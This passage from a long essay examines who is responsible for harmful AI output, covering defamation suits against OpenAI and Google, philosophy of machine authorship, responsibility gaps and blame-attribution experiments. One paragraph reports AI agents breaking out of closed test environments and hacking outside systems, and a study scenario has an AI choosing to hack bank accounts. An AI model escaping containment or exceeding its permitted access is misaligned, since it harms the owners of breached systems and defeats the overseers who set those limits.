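Second, Walters could not show fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make things up. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for any mistake, however careful it was, which is strict liability and not negligence. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he had none. Because he was a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, but he did not rebut an expert who described OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors as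 industry-leading.

Third, he conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, and he had not made the request for a retraction that punitive damages required.

Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the claim was so weak that others can learn only a little from it. That seems right, because the first ground depended on an unusually well-informed reader, and the second partly on evidence that Walters never offered. But the court compared OpenAI with a reasonable publisher, not a toolmaker. It treated the company as a possible defendant in its own right, though it found no basis for liability.

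The weight the court gave to disclaimers is more troubling. AEI, a Washington think tank, points out that the ruling rewards companies for being open about their products' errors. But Goldman observes that if a general warning always defeated a claim, bringing these lawsuits would be pointless. Companies would also have an incentive to advertise a product as useful for finding things out while telling users in the terms of service not to rely on it.

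### What the Delaware court decided in Starbuck

Unlike Walters, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck had a record of complaints made before the statements he sued over. In December 2023 he wrote publicly to Google that its chatbot Bard had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, according to his lawsuit, she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck sent two written notices to Google's legal department, on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

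The suit concerns 22 outputs, the first from 14 August, two days after the second notice. They include false reports that several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, that he had abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and that he had shot a man in the leg. In the opinion, the claim is based on these outputs, and Bard's earlier statements are only background, although *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in Claims Journal, presents the case as being about them.

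Google asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. At that stage a Delaware judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, an easier test to meet than the one in federal courts. On 24 July 2026 Adams refused Google's request on every point.

To show publication, Starbuck relied partly on an answer from Google's own AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. He also described two people who had approached him after reading such claims. Google objected that, by citing the AI's answer, he was asking the court to distrust the system about everything else. Adams replied that the figure might still be true. She did not follow Walters because the Georgia court had ruled on a full record of what Riehl saw and knew, and because Delaware law does not require that the reader believed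 the statement. She could not tell at this stage who had seen Google's disclaimers or what they contained.

As evidence of actual malice, Starbuck pointed to another answer from the AI, that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people whose politics its executives dislike. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not discard it before the evidence was in. If the theory were true, the system would be producing falsehoods by design, as in Nickel's coffee-shop example, but with a person's reputation at stake.

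The evidence for it is very thin. A language model asked about its own design or its past conversations can invent a confident answer, just as it can invent a criminal conviction. The opinion doesn't indicate that Google's system had access to records that would support an answer about either.

The notices are much better evidence. Google argued that they went to its lawyers, not to the engineers responsible for the outputs. Adams was not convinced that the lawyers fell outside the responsible group, because creating and managing an AI system is a team effort. She had not seen the notices, but thought it possible that they identified the same false claims and that the responsible people at Google read them and did nothing. Starbuck will still have to prove that those people acted with actual malice.

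Adams did not decide the largest question, whether AI output can be defamatory. Google assumed that it can for the purposes of its motion, and she expressly took no position on whether Starbuck's claim is viable in that respect. She also did not decide what effect the disclaimers had. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), recorded six days later, Volokh and Jane Bambauer discussed the ruling, including why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content and Delaware's unusually permissive pleading rules. Under Delaware's rules, getting past a motion to dismiss indicates little about who will eventually win. There seems to have been no further ruling in the case as of early December 2026.

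### Whether anyone has asserted anything

Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, would deny that a chatbot's output is an assertion. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means committing oneself to defend it with reasons and to act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no thought of leaving, has not grasped what the words mean. A parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things is at most a measuring instrument. They argue that machines are like the parrot. Nobody can hold a machine to account for its words, so its words are not testimony and give us no reason to believe anything unless a human vouches for them.

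This creates what they call a testimony gap, a counterpart of the responsibility gap. The output is worthless as evidence unless someone vouches for it. But people often can't check the output or how the machine produced it, and it may be unjust to hold them to claims they never made. Applied to a company, the objection is that its chatbot made no assertion for the company to inherit, and that treating the company as the speaker anyway may be unfair.

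Libel law answers the first half, because it does not require the defendant to have asserted anything in Brandom's sense. Other people wrote the advertisement in *Sullivan*, but the newspaper escaped liability because its staff did not know the advertisement contained false statements, not because the words were someone else's. A false accusation does damage through what readers understand it to say, however it was produced.

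Sparrow and Flenady's own account leaves room for a reply to the worry about unfairness, because they accept that a person can be justified in vouching for a machine without fully understanding it, if the machine has a record of reliability and the person can judge that record. A company that offers a chatbot as a source of information invites people to trust it, and can measure how often it goes wrong. It therefore looks very much as if the company is vouching for the chatbot, even if its terms of service say otherwise. The worry is stronger for an individual engineer, or for a small deployer that rents a model and knows little about how the developer trained it.

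The objection also remains strong where the law requires a guilty mind, because calling the company the speaker does not show that anyone there knew the claim was false or doubted it. Before a complaint arrives, there may be nobody at the company who has even heard of the person the claim is about.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises a different difficulty for proxies. When one person tells another something, the commitment is between those two people, and the essay argues that chatbots leave a gap in this relationship. The gap may matter a good deal to a user who feels deceived, but it matters less in defamation because the injured person was never part of the conversation.

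### The cost of answering for errors

The other serious worry is that a company liable for each mistake might stop answering, since a system that answers questions about millions of people will get some of them wrong however carefully the company builds it. The Georgia court made this point when it said Walters's argument would leave OpenAI unable to operate ChatGPT at all without facing liability.

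This is a convincing argument against strict liability, but treating the output as the company's speech doesn't require strict liability. Newspapers also make mistakes, and they have to show reasonable care. Volokh concedes in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* that the costs could still be substantial, because once courts allow any claims over AI output, many more will follow, sound or not. Juries would also have to decide which safeguards are technically feasible. He compares this with lawsuits over cars, medicines and surgery, where juries already judge such questions.

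Goldman notes that OpenAI is large enough to set a standard based on industry practice and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may struggle to. Liability could then burden OpenAI's competitors more than OpenAI itself.

Basing liability on notice can suppress true information, because someone who did commit fraud can also write to a company and call the reports false. If the company's safest response to any complaint is to stop discussing the person, accurate reports will disappear along with the inventions. A sensible rule would have to let the company look into the complaint before acting on it.

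### The accusation case before and after notice

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a new teacher's background, and it falsely answers that the teacher was convicted of theft at a previous school, with a made-up court date and quotation from a local newspaper.

Nobody has complained yet, but the answer has reached someone other than the teacher, so it has been published. The parent, unlike Riehl, has no particular reason to doubt it, so the argument that no reasonable reader would take it as fact is much weaker, though a prominent warning would still help the company. The teacher is probably a private individual and needs to prove only negligence. After Walters, that requires evidence of what a careful company would have done, such as expert testimony that others check quotations or search for a source before reporting a conviction. Without that evidence, the teacher probably loses. A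 senator in the same position would almost certainly lose, since nobody at the company knew about the statement.

Now suppose the teacher finds out and writes to the company, quoting the answer and pointing out that the newspaper article does not exist. A bare denial proves little, because people also deny true stories, but an employee can easily check this complaint by looking for the article and the court case. If the company does nothing and the next parent gets the same answer, it is in nearly the same position as a newspaper that reprints a story after learning that the reporter made it up. The company can no longer claim that nobody there knew, and even the senator has a case.

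However, the next parent may well get a different answer, because the system composes each one afresh. The new answer might describe an assault instead of a theft, and the company had notice only of the theft accusation. Starbuck's list of outputs shows how varied the false claims about one person can be. It would be strange if this variety protected the company, since a newspaper that knows a columnist invents crimes about a certain man cannot plead ignorance when the next column contains a new one. The company now knows that its system generates false accusations of crime against this teacher, and it can check any answer that links the teacher's name with an offence. If it makes a serious effort to do so and a false answer still gets through, recklessness becomes hard to prove, and the teacher would have to argue that the effort was negligent.

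It also matters who receives the letter. A deployer that rents the model from a separate developer can filter answers about the teacher at once but cannot retrain the model, while the developer can retrain it but may never hear of the complaint. Nickel assigned responsibility to whoever deploys the system, which makes the deployer the speaker. But the same fabrication may appear in every other product built on that model, whose deployers have not received a letter.

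## The view that the system is the author, or that nobody is

In the example of the teacher, the parent only asked a question, and nobody at the company had ever heard of the teacher. Neither the parent nor the company chose the words of the accusation. This is a difficulty for the view that the user or the company is the speaker, and it is the starting point for two other views. On the first, the system is the author because it determined the words. On the second, the accusation has no author because only something with a mind can determine words the way an author does.

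### Why a text might have no author

The philosophers van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) defend the no-author view. They imagine a student, Alice, who submits a paper that ChatGPT produced. Her teacher, who doesn't know this, gives it the highest mark and says she learned something from it. The teacher is praising an author, but it is unclear who that could be.

They call their position conservative and compare it with two others. Liberals think ChatGPT is an author in the full sense, with knowledge and intentions. Moderates also call it an author but don't credit it with a mind. They say either that we can treat it as if it had beliefs, because this helps us predict what it will do, or that authorship requires only producing coherent and novel text.

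The conservative argument begins with how people normally write. They intend to write, know what they are writing about, use their own words, and produce a text that is about something. Van Woudenberg and colleagues argue that ChatGPT meets only the last of these conditions. They see no need to attribute beliefs or intentions to it, because its choice of each word by probability explains what it does.

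They also ask why people want to know who wrote a text. Readers use the answer to track a writer's record, to judge how seriously to take the text (a declaration of war matters more from a president than from a little niece), and to decide who has to explain it, who deserves praise or blame for it, and who should pay for any damage. With ChatGPT there is nobody to fill these roles, so calling it an author would be pointless as well as false.

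They reach the same conclusion by considering speech acts. They use the philosopher William Alston's account, which, like Green and Michel's, ties assertion to being open to blame for a falsehood. ChatGPT has more than once produced the sentence "The capital of The Netherlands is Rotterdam", but it has not asserted this, because it cannot open itself to blame. Nor does it take on an obligation by producing the words "I promise to help you paint your house". They say only that present systems lack what authorship requires, and leave open whether a future machine could have it.

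Some of their supporting arguments are now dated. They wrote that ChatGPT is right only by luck, because it senses nothing and nobody designed it to be truthful. Many systems now accept photographs and look things up, and developers work to reduce errors. But the argument from responsibility still holds, because a system has nothing to lose by being wrong, however accurate it is.

Liberals about authorship can appeal to ordinary speech. "You didn't write this essay, ChatGPT did" sounds as true as "You didn't write this essay, your tutor did". Van Woudenberg and colleagues reply that people also say an automatic door "knew" they were there, and nobody takes that literally. A teacher who says this to a student about ChatGPT is annoyed because the work isn't the student's, whoever or whatever produced it.

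Their main objection to moderates is that if ChatGPT is the author of a racist text, we should be ready to blame ChatGPT and expect it to explain or excuse itself, but it is pointless to blame a system that feels no guilt or shame. This objection works only if every author must be something we can blame, which a defender of machine authorship can deny.

### How an authorless text can acquire an author

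Suppose a snail crossing a beach leaves a trail that looks like the words "I love you". Nobody would read it as a declaration of love, but it becomes one if your partner writes "Really!" underneath and signs it. Van Woudenberg and colleagues think people can make ChatGPT's texts their own in the same way. On this view, a parent who reads the accusation against the teacher becomes its author only after sending it to the rest of the school as fact.

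They also accept that an executive who tells a secretary to let the team know about tomorrow's meeting is the author of the resulting message, although the secretary picks the words. They don't say whether this could apply to someone who instructs ChatGPT. It is hard to see why not, since the secretary has some claim to authorship and ChatGPT, in their view, has none. The user in the photograph case specifies what the picture should show, much as the executive specifies what the message should convey. If that is enough to make the user the author, the no-author view applies mainly to content nobody asked for, like the false accusation.

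They also claim that when an authorless text is offensive, there is nobody to turn to for compensation, not even OpenAI. This is wrong as a statement about law. A tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake without needing to identify an author. But they distinguish an author's responsibility for a text from a company's responsibility for making such texts possible, as one might distinguish a murderer's responsibility from a gun manufacturer's. Their claim is more plausible if it means that nobody owes compensation as the author, though someone may still owe it for another reason.

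### Authors who cannot answer for their work

The Committee on Publication Ethics, an influential adviser to academic journals, says that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. The Oxford philosopher Neil Levy, in *AI Authorship*, objects that journals don't hold people to this standard. A co-author who analysed the data for a scientific paper may barely understand its hypothesis, and the lead authors may be unable to judge the analysis, so sometimes nobody can answer for the whole paper. Researchers also ask language models to raise objections to their arguments and then to rebut those objections, work that would earn a human co-authorship in some fields.

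Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that machines cannot answer for a paper, but argues that science already has authors who can't. He sets out three options for journals: they can drop responsibility as a condition of authorship, keep it and exclude machines but also change how they treat people, or require each author to answer only for their own contribution.

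The last option is the most natural way to describe the data analyst, who can at least defend the analysis, but it does little to support calling the machine an author. A chatbot will produce reasons for a paragraph if asked, but nothing happens to it if the reasons are bad. Levy's examples also come from teams, and he accepts that papers should for now have some human authors. The false accusation has no human co-author who could answer for it in the system's place.

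Still, he gives good grounds for separating authorship from blame, and there are everyday examples too. A five-year-old who writes an insulting note to a neighbour is its author, but few people would blame the child as they would an adult. If a generative system is an author in this sense, it could be the author of a libel without being blameworthy for it. The liberal or moderate can then say that the system wrote the racist text but that blaming the system would be a mistake.

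The disagreement between the two sides therefore matters less than it first seemed. Both can agree that the system determined the words and cannot be blamed for them, but they disagree about whether to call it an author. Calling it an author creates the risk that a user or a company will point to the machine in the hope of avoiding scrutiny.

### The responsibility gap

If the machine is not to blame, perhaps nobody is. Andreas Matthias named this problem in his 2004 article *The responsibility gap*. One of his examples, which *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes at length, is a lift in an office tower that learns from traffic in the building to reduce waiting times. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and a missed meeting costs the firm a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift changed its own program after installation, so nobody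 at the factory could have predicted or controlled what it did. The manufacturer might be at fault for failing to warn buyers, but Matthias treats that as a separate matter.

His argument relies on two common conditions for responsibility, control over an event and the ability to foresee it. Critics such as Daniel Tigard don't accept that a gap follows. They say cases like the lift are better seen as accidents, for which we shouldn't expect to find anyone responsible. Someone can also always reply that the company should have tested more.

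A typical chatbot also differs from Matthias's lift because its model usually stays the same between conversations until the developer updates it, so the company usually can't argue that its product changed itself after release. A responsibility gap remains only if the company had to foresee the particular sentence to be responsible for it.

Guido Löhr, who wrote the essay on chatbots, thinks that they open a distinct gap that is harder to dismiss as an accident. It concerns what speakers owe their hearers, whereas the testimony gap concerns whether hearers have reason to believe a machine. If a friend tells you that the bank is open on Sundays, the friend is answerable to you, not to the public at large, for whether that is true, and the same goes for promises. People cannot describe a conversation with a chatbot without words like "said" and "promised", which imply that somebody has such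 obligations, but nobody seems to have them when the speaker is a chatbot.

The usual reply is that a proxy takes on the obligations. Nickel, and Green and Michel, hold that the chatbot speaks on behalf of a person or company, which is then bound by what it says. Löhr accepts this for some exchanges. For example, someone who orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks has a complaint against Amazon. But he also imagines a future Alexa that learns its owner's habits at home, with a manual warning that this may take a year. The owner asks it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong with it and explain that it is still learning. Löhr thinks Amazon is not responsible for this mistake, though it would be if the mistakes continued after the learning period, because the product would then be defective. So the conversation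 seems to create an obligation that Amazon does not have, and no human can take it over.

He concludes that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to some chatbots, the option he prefers, or accept that they don't really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do.

In the example, Amazon escapes responsibility because its manual warned buyers to expect mistakes, but people dispute whether such a warning should have that effect. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for a single wrong answer without asking whether the chatbot was defective overall. Löhr also concedes that companies are responsible when their chatbots produce racist or sexist remarks, because the companies can fix the problem. It would be strange to treat an invented crime or a sexual image of a real person differently. His gap then remains mainly for users whom a chatbot fails, as in conversations about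 self-harm. Holding the chatbot responsible would do little for them, since it has no money and cannot be sorry.

### Thaler v. Perlmutter

The best-known legal test of machine authorship concerned a harmless picture. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, an image made by his system, the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as the author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

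The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the appeals court looked at what the Act's other provisions assume about authors. Authors can own property, since copyright initially belongs to them, and they can sign documents. Their lifespans determine how long protection lasts, and their widows, widowers and children may inherit rights. The Act refers to machines as things that people use. Thaler also argued that the machine was like an employee whose work belongs to the employer, but the rule about employees' work concerns who owns a work and couldn't remove the need for a human author.

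The judges did not have to decide whether the Creativity Machine was creative. They mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and left it to Congress and the Copyright Office to deal with such machines if they are ever built. So *Thaler* gives little support to the philosophical claim that a text needs a mind behind it. It also has limited bearing on harmful content. Lacking a legal author prevents a picture from being copyrighted, but it doesn't stop a false accusation from ruining someone, and liability for libel depends on who published the accusation.

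### Risky agents without intentions

Much of the law depends on what someone knew or intended. If a machine has no intentions and the people behind it never considered the particular output, a company could avoid liability by replacing its staff with software. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address this danger in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024).

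Ayres and Balkin accept that present AI systems have no intentions in the human sense, and propose that the law stop looking for them. The law already has objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do or treat people as intending the foreseeable results of their actions. Ayres and Balkin would apply these standards to the people and organisations that design, deploy and use AI systems. In their view, an employer who replaces an employee with a program should not get a lower duty of care. In a defamation case, a court would ask whether the company took reasonable precautions against false accusations, instead of looking for intent in the model.

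They compare the software to an agent because the law has long dealt with people who act through others and answer for the risks. They do not want to put the software on trial, though the word "agent" in their title could suggest that. The proposal is attractive to someone who thinks the false accusation has no author, because it explains how somebody can still be liable.

It is less complete where the law requires proof of a state of mind. A court can't replace the actual malice standard with reasonable care, because the Constitution requires public figures to prove actual malice. A senator might argue that the company was reckless in designing the system, but that would take evidence of what its staff knew about the risk.

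### The Ninth Circuit on who does the accessing

In August 2026 a federal appeals court had to decide who acts when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as composing answers, visits a website. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser called Comet, whose agent, the Assistant, can shop for the user. Amazon didn't want the Assistant in its store. It sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and won a preliminary injunction the following March, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts.

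The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, which the court read to mean a person. It wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so the court held that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. FindLaw reports that Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

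The ruling is narrow, though it seems to support the view that the user is responsible and the system is a tool. McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims, which include libel. In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman adds that a company that does enough to help its users may become the one who acts, though the threshold is undefined. The technical facts also differ for an image generator, because the company's servers usually make the picture, whereas in this case the user's own browser contacted Amazon.

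Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, compares the case with events a few weeks earlier that involved no user. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found similar break-ins. Some of its agents had been told that everything around them was simulated, but a configuration error had made that untrue. Masnick reports a general expectation that neither company broke the hacking law, partly because the law requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. This is close to a real responsibility gap, and it arises for the reason that worried Ayres and Balkin, but the gap is in one statute. The companies chose to run the tests and built the barriers that failed, so a negligence claim could at least name them as defendants.

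### Delaware's plan for companies run by AI

A legislature could also create a new kind of legal entity that people could sue. Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated, is considering a type of business called an artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) presented the plan in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the partnership that is developing it.

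An AIC could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its single owner, a person or another company, would have to provide it with enough capital. The AIC would have to log its activities and tell the people it deals with that it is an authorised test. A committee would decide which companies to admit, and officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it. The programme would end after 30 months, and consumer-protection and criminal law would apply throughout.

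Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that this gives injured people a definite party to claim against. The chair of the committee behind the plan told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that AI agents already make transactions with no clear party accountable when something goes wrong. But the plan also protects the owner, who would have to pay the AIC's debts only after failing to fund it properly or using it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. The bill's main drafter described this protection as the incentive to take part.

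Delaware's plan to let AI run companies is far from becoming law. In October, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On 19 November, Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the state legislature. She also reported that the bill would exempt from public-records requests many of the records AICs give regulators, which could make it harder for outsiders to learn what went wrong.

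Legal personality would not make the system an author. The legal person would be the AIC, not the agent that manages it, and ordinary companies have long been legal persons without anyone thinking that they write their own letters. In practice, a claimant would need to know how much money the AIC has. If an AIC ran the chatbot that accused the teacher, the teacher could sue it, but might recover no more than the capital its owner had put in. An existing company that offers the same chatbot directly has all its assets at risk.

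The teacher would still have to prove fault. An AIC might have no staff responsible for what its chatbot publishes. In that case, a public figure in the teacher's position could sue the AIC but would have nobody whose knowledge could prove the case, unless Delaware also adopted something like Ayres and Balkin's objective standards.

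## The view that responsibility does not depend on authorship

A fourth view holds that a person's responsibility for a harm depends on what they contribute to it, what they know about it and what they intend, regardless of who or what chose the words. Unlike the earlier views, it does not begin by looking for an author or a speaker. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security for an assassin shares the blame for the murder without firing a shot. On this view, a company that helps a user produce a libel can likewise share the blame for it.

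This view leaves open whether a generator can be an author. It also allows several parties to be responsible at once, each to a different degree, though those degrees are hard to work out.

### Grading a contributor's blame

The most detailed scheme for doing so comes from *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, who worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. They had in mind dilemmas such as whether to supply a warlord to reach starving people. Their later summary, *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. A co-principal does more, because their act is part of the wrong itself. Each member of a gang that robs a bank is a co-principal, including the lookout.

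A contributor's blame depends on four factors, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online guide to the book, combines as follows:

$$\text{blame} = (R \times B \times C) + (R \times S)$$

$B$ is how bad the wrong is, and $C$ is how much the person contributed to it. $S$ is how far the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose. $R$ is the person's responsibility for the contribution. It requires that the person acted voluntarily and knew, or could and should have known, that the act could contribute to someone else's conduct and that the other person's conduct was wrong.

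Because $R$ multiplies everything else, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no blame, even though she contributes a great deal. $S$ is only added, so a person who dislikes the wrong can still be to blame for helping with it. Nobody can measure these quantities, and Lepora and Goodin offer the formula as an aid to decisions. Its main use is to show which facts matter and how they interact.

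The contribution factor has several parts. One of them, centrality, is a matter of how much the wrong depends on the contribution. Lepora and Goodin consider all the ways in which the wrong might come about, $N$, and the ways for which this particular contribution is necessary, $M$. If $p_i$ is the probability of each way, then

$$\text{centrality} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} p_i}{\sum_{i \in N} p_i}$$

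The probabilities are those a person could reasonably have estimated before acting, since morality is supposed to guide action. The other parts include proximity (how many choices and chance events lie between the contribution and the wrong), whether the contribution can be reversed, and whether the contributor helped make the plan or only went along with it.

### The photograph case, factor by factor

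Suppose the deployer and the developer are separate organisations. The user who asks for a sexualised picture of a real person is the principal wrongdoer. The formula therefore strictly applies only to the deployer and the developer, but the comparison is still useful.

| Factor | User | Deployer | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Badness of the wrong | The same for all | The same for all | The same for all |
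| Knowledge | Knows whose face it is and what the picture will show | Unaware of this request, but can find out how often people make similar ones | Can test what the model will produce, but knows less about who will use it |
| Centrality | Necessary in every version of events | Necessary unless the user would have gone elsewhere | Necessary wherever the user would have used a product built on this model |
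| Proximity | Makes the last human choice | Chose earlier to accept photographs and set the filters | Further back, with the deployer's choices in between |
| Reversibility | Can delete the picture, but not copies that others have saved | Can switch the feature off | Can update a model it hosts, but cannot recall one it has published |
| Planning | Made the plan | None, unless it designed the product for this use | None, unless it trained the model for this use |
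| Shared purpose | Complete | Usually none | Usually none |

All three act voluntarily, so the companies' responsibility depends on what they knew or should have known. A deployer that has carefully tested and just launched a photo-editing feature might have little reason to expect such pictures. After a month of complaints, it has every reason to expect them and is much more to blame, even if the feature and the user's request are exactly the same.

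Centrality gives a less obvious result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if a user obtains such a picture, the probability is 0.6 that it comes from this deployer's product, 0.3 that it comes from a rival's and 0.1 that someone fakes it by hand. The deployer's centrality is then 0.6. If the rival's product runs on the same model, the developer's centrality is 0.9, although the developer is further from the harm. "They would have got it somewhere else" is therefore a better excuse for a deployer than for the developer of a widely used model. It does not excuse a deployer whose users would not have made such pictures if the product had not offered to.

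Classifying the companies as mere contributors is open to challenge, because the deployer's computers make the picture, and making it is the wrong, or at least a large part of it. But Lepora and Goodin's co-principals normally share a plan, and a general-purpose deployer has no plan to violate anyone. Two examples in the online guide to their book suggest where to draw the line. A researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to later misuse of it, while consultants who customise and install a system so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. A company that sells an app for undressing people in photographs is like the consultants. A company that offers a general image editor is closer to the researcher but, unlike the researcher, keeps operating the system after learning how people use it.

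### Whether complicity requires intent

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues instead that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in it. Under his theory, a company that foresees abusive pictures but doesn't want them would not be accountable for them. The US Supreme Court's intent rule in Cox is closer to Kutz's theory than to Lepora and Goodin's.

Holly Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, argues that Kutz's theory spreads accountability too widely within a group. She imagines that Manu clears a park for his workmates' rugby game by kicking over a picnic and spitting in the salad. On Kutz's theory, the workmates are accountable for this too, because Manu acted in the service of their game. She prefers Lepora and Goodin's account and uses it to argue that many people who buy sweatshop clothes are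 complicit in how the clothes are made.

Shoppers don't know which worker made a shirt or whether buying it will cause the shop to order another. Lawford-Smith thinks they are still responsible, since the general pattern is well known. A deployer is in a similar position when it knows that some requests are abusive but not which ones. Lawford-Smith also accepts that a small enough risk of injustice may be permissible. That seems right for deployers too, so how often a product fails matters to the blame, as well as the fact that it sometimes fails.

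Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity is less useful in the accusation case. A company is complicit only if it contributes to someone else's wrongdoing, but the user asked an innocent question, and a system that cannot be blamed is not a wrongdoer either. If the company is responsible, it must be for its own wrong, such as carelessly offering a product that generates false accusations of crime.

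### Less credit for the same blame

*Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) focuses on carelessness. On traditional theories of blame, a person can be responsible for a bad result through recklessness or negligence, without intending it. Credit for a good result is harder to earn because it takes effort, talent or sacrifice, and generators remove much of the effort. A user who gets a fine essay from a short request therefore deserves little credit for it, but a user who publishes a false and damaging article obtained in the same way deserves as much blame as if they had written it themselves.

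If Porsdam Mann and colleagues are right, the copyright argument for the tool view is weaker than it looked, because a user may have no claim to a generated poem and still be fully to blame for a generated libel. The blame comes from what the user did with the text, so it doesn't depend on having written it.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues would hold people accountable for errors in text that they use in ways that harm others, so their argument does not cover someone who only reads a false accusation. They also leave room for the company's responsibility, since they ask developers to warn of inaccuracies and improve moderation.

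### The four-country experiment

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues surveyed people in four countries in 2023 to find out whether ordinary people see the asymmetry (*Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, 2024). The final sample of 1,802 included 448 people in the United Kingdom, 463 in the United States, 603 in China and 288 in Singapore.

Each participant read about Robin, who produced a blog post, skimmed it and published it online. Robin used either an ordinary language model, a model fine-tuned on Robin's own earlier writing, or no model. The post was either very helpful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

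Robin received a good deal less credit for writing the post with the ordinary model than for writing it without a model. The average rating was about 25 points lower in the United States, 19 in the United Kingdom and 12 in China. (A programming error made this comparison unusable in Singapore.) The personalised model restored most of the credit, and Robin's rating with it in those three countries was not significantly lower than with no model.

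The results for blame were different. Using a model did not significantly reduce it in any country. It made no significant difference in the United States and China, while British participants blamed Robin more for using one, by 11 points for the ordinary model and 13 for the personalised one. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

This is fairly good evidence that people won't accept "the AI wrote it" as an excuse from someone who publishes carelessly. It doesn't prove that blame is exactly equal, since a real difference can be too small for a survey to detect. In the American sample, Robin's blame was about 5 points higher with the ordinary model, which could be chance. The researchers also warn against comparing the credit and blame ratings directly, because the two used separate scales. A more important limitation here is that participants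 rated only Robin, not the company or the system.

### Dividing blame among user, company and system

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies that did ask about the others. Their story is about an AI system that hacks bank accounts rather than one that produces harmful content, but its variations resemble the cases here. In one version the user tells the system to make money by hacking, much as the user in the photograph case specifies the wrong. In another the user only asks it to make money and the system chooses to hack, which is more like a system inventing a crime in response to an innocent question.

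When the user specified the hacking, British and American participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 on average and the system's at 47. When the system chose the hacking, its rating was 74 and the user's was 50. Letting the system choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. Participants evidently cared about who chose the harmful act, even though the system carried it out every time.

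They also judged people more harshly than machines. In a reversed version, an AI system tells a person to make money and the person chooses to hack. They gave that person a blame rating of about 94, 20 points higher than they gave the system for the same choice.

In another study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the harm, and their ratings of the user fell, especially when the user had asked only for money. Their ratings of the system hardly changed. Participants rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could have blamed the developer without blaming the user less.

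Courts often require jurors to divide fault into percentages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign the blame they would put on an AI system when it cannot bear any. They gave 199 American participants two accidents each from a set of four, including a leaked manuscript and a harmful weight-loss plan. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. They then learned that the system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

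In the first round, 36% of participants put some fault on the system in at least one case. Three of them gave identical answers about the manuscript, and then went different ways:

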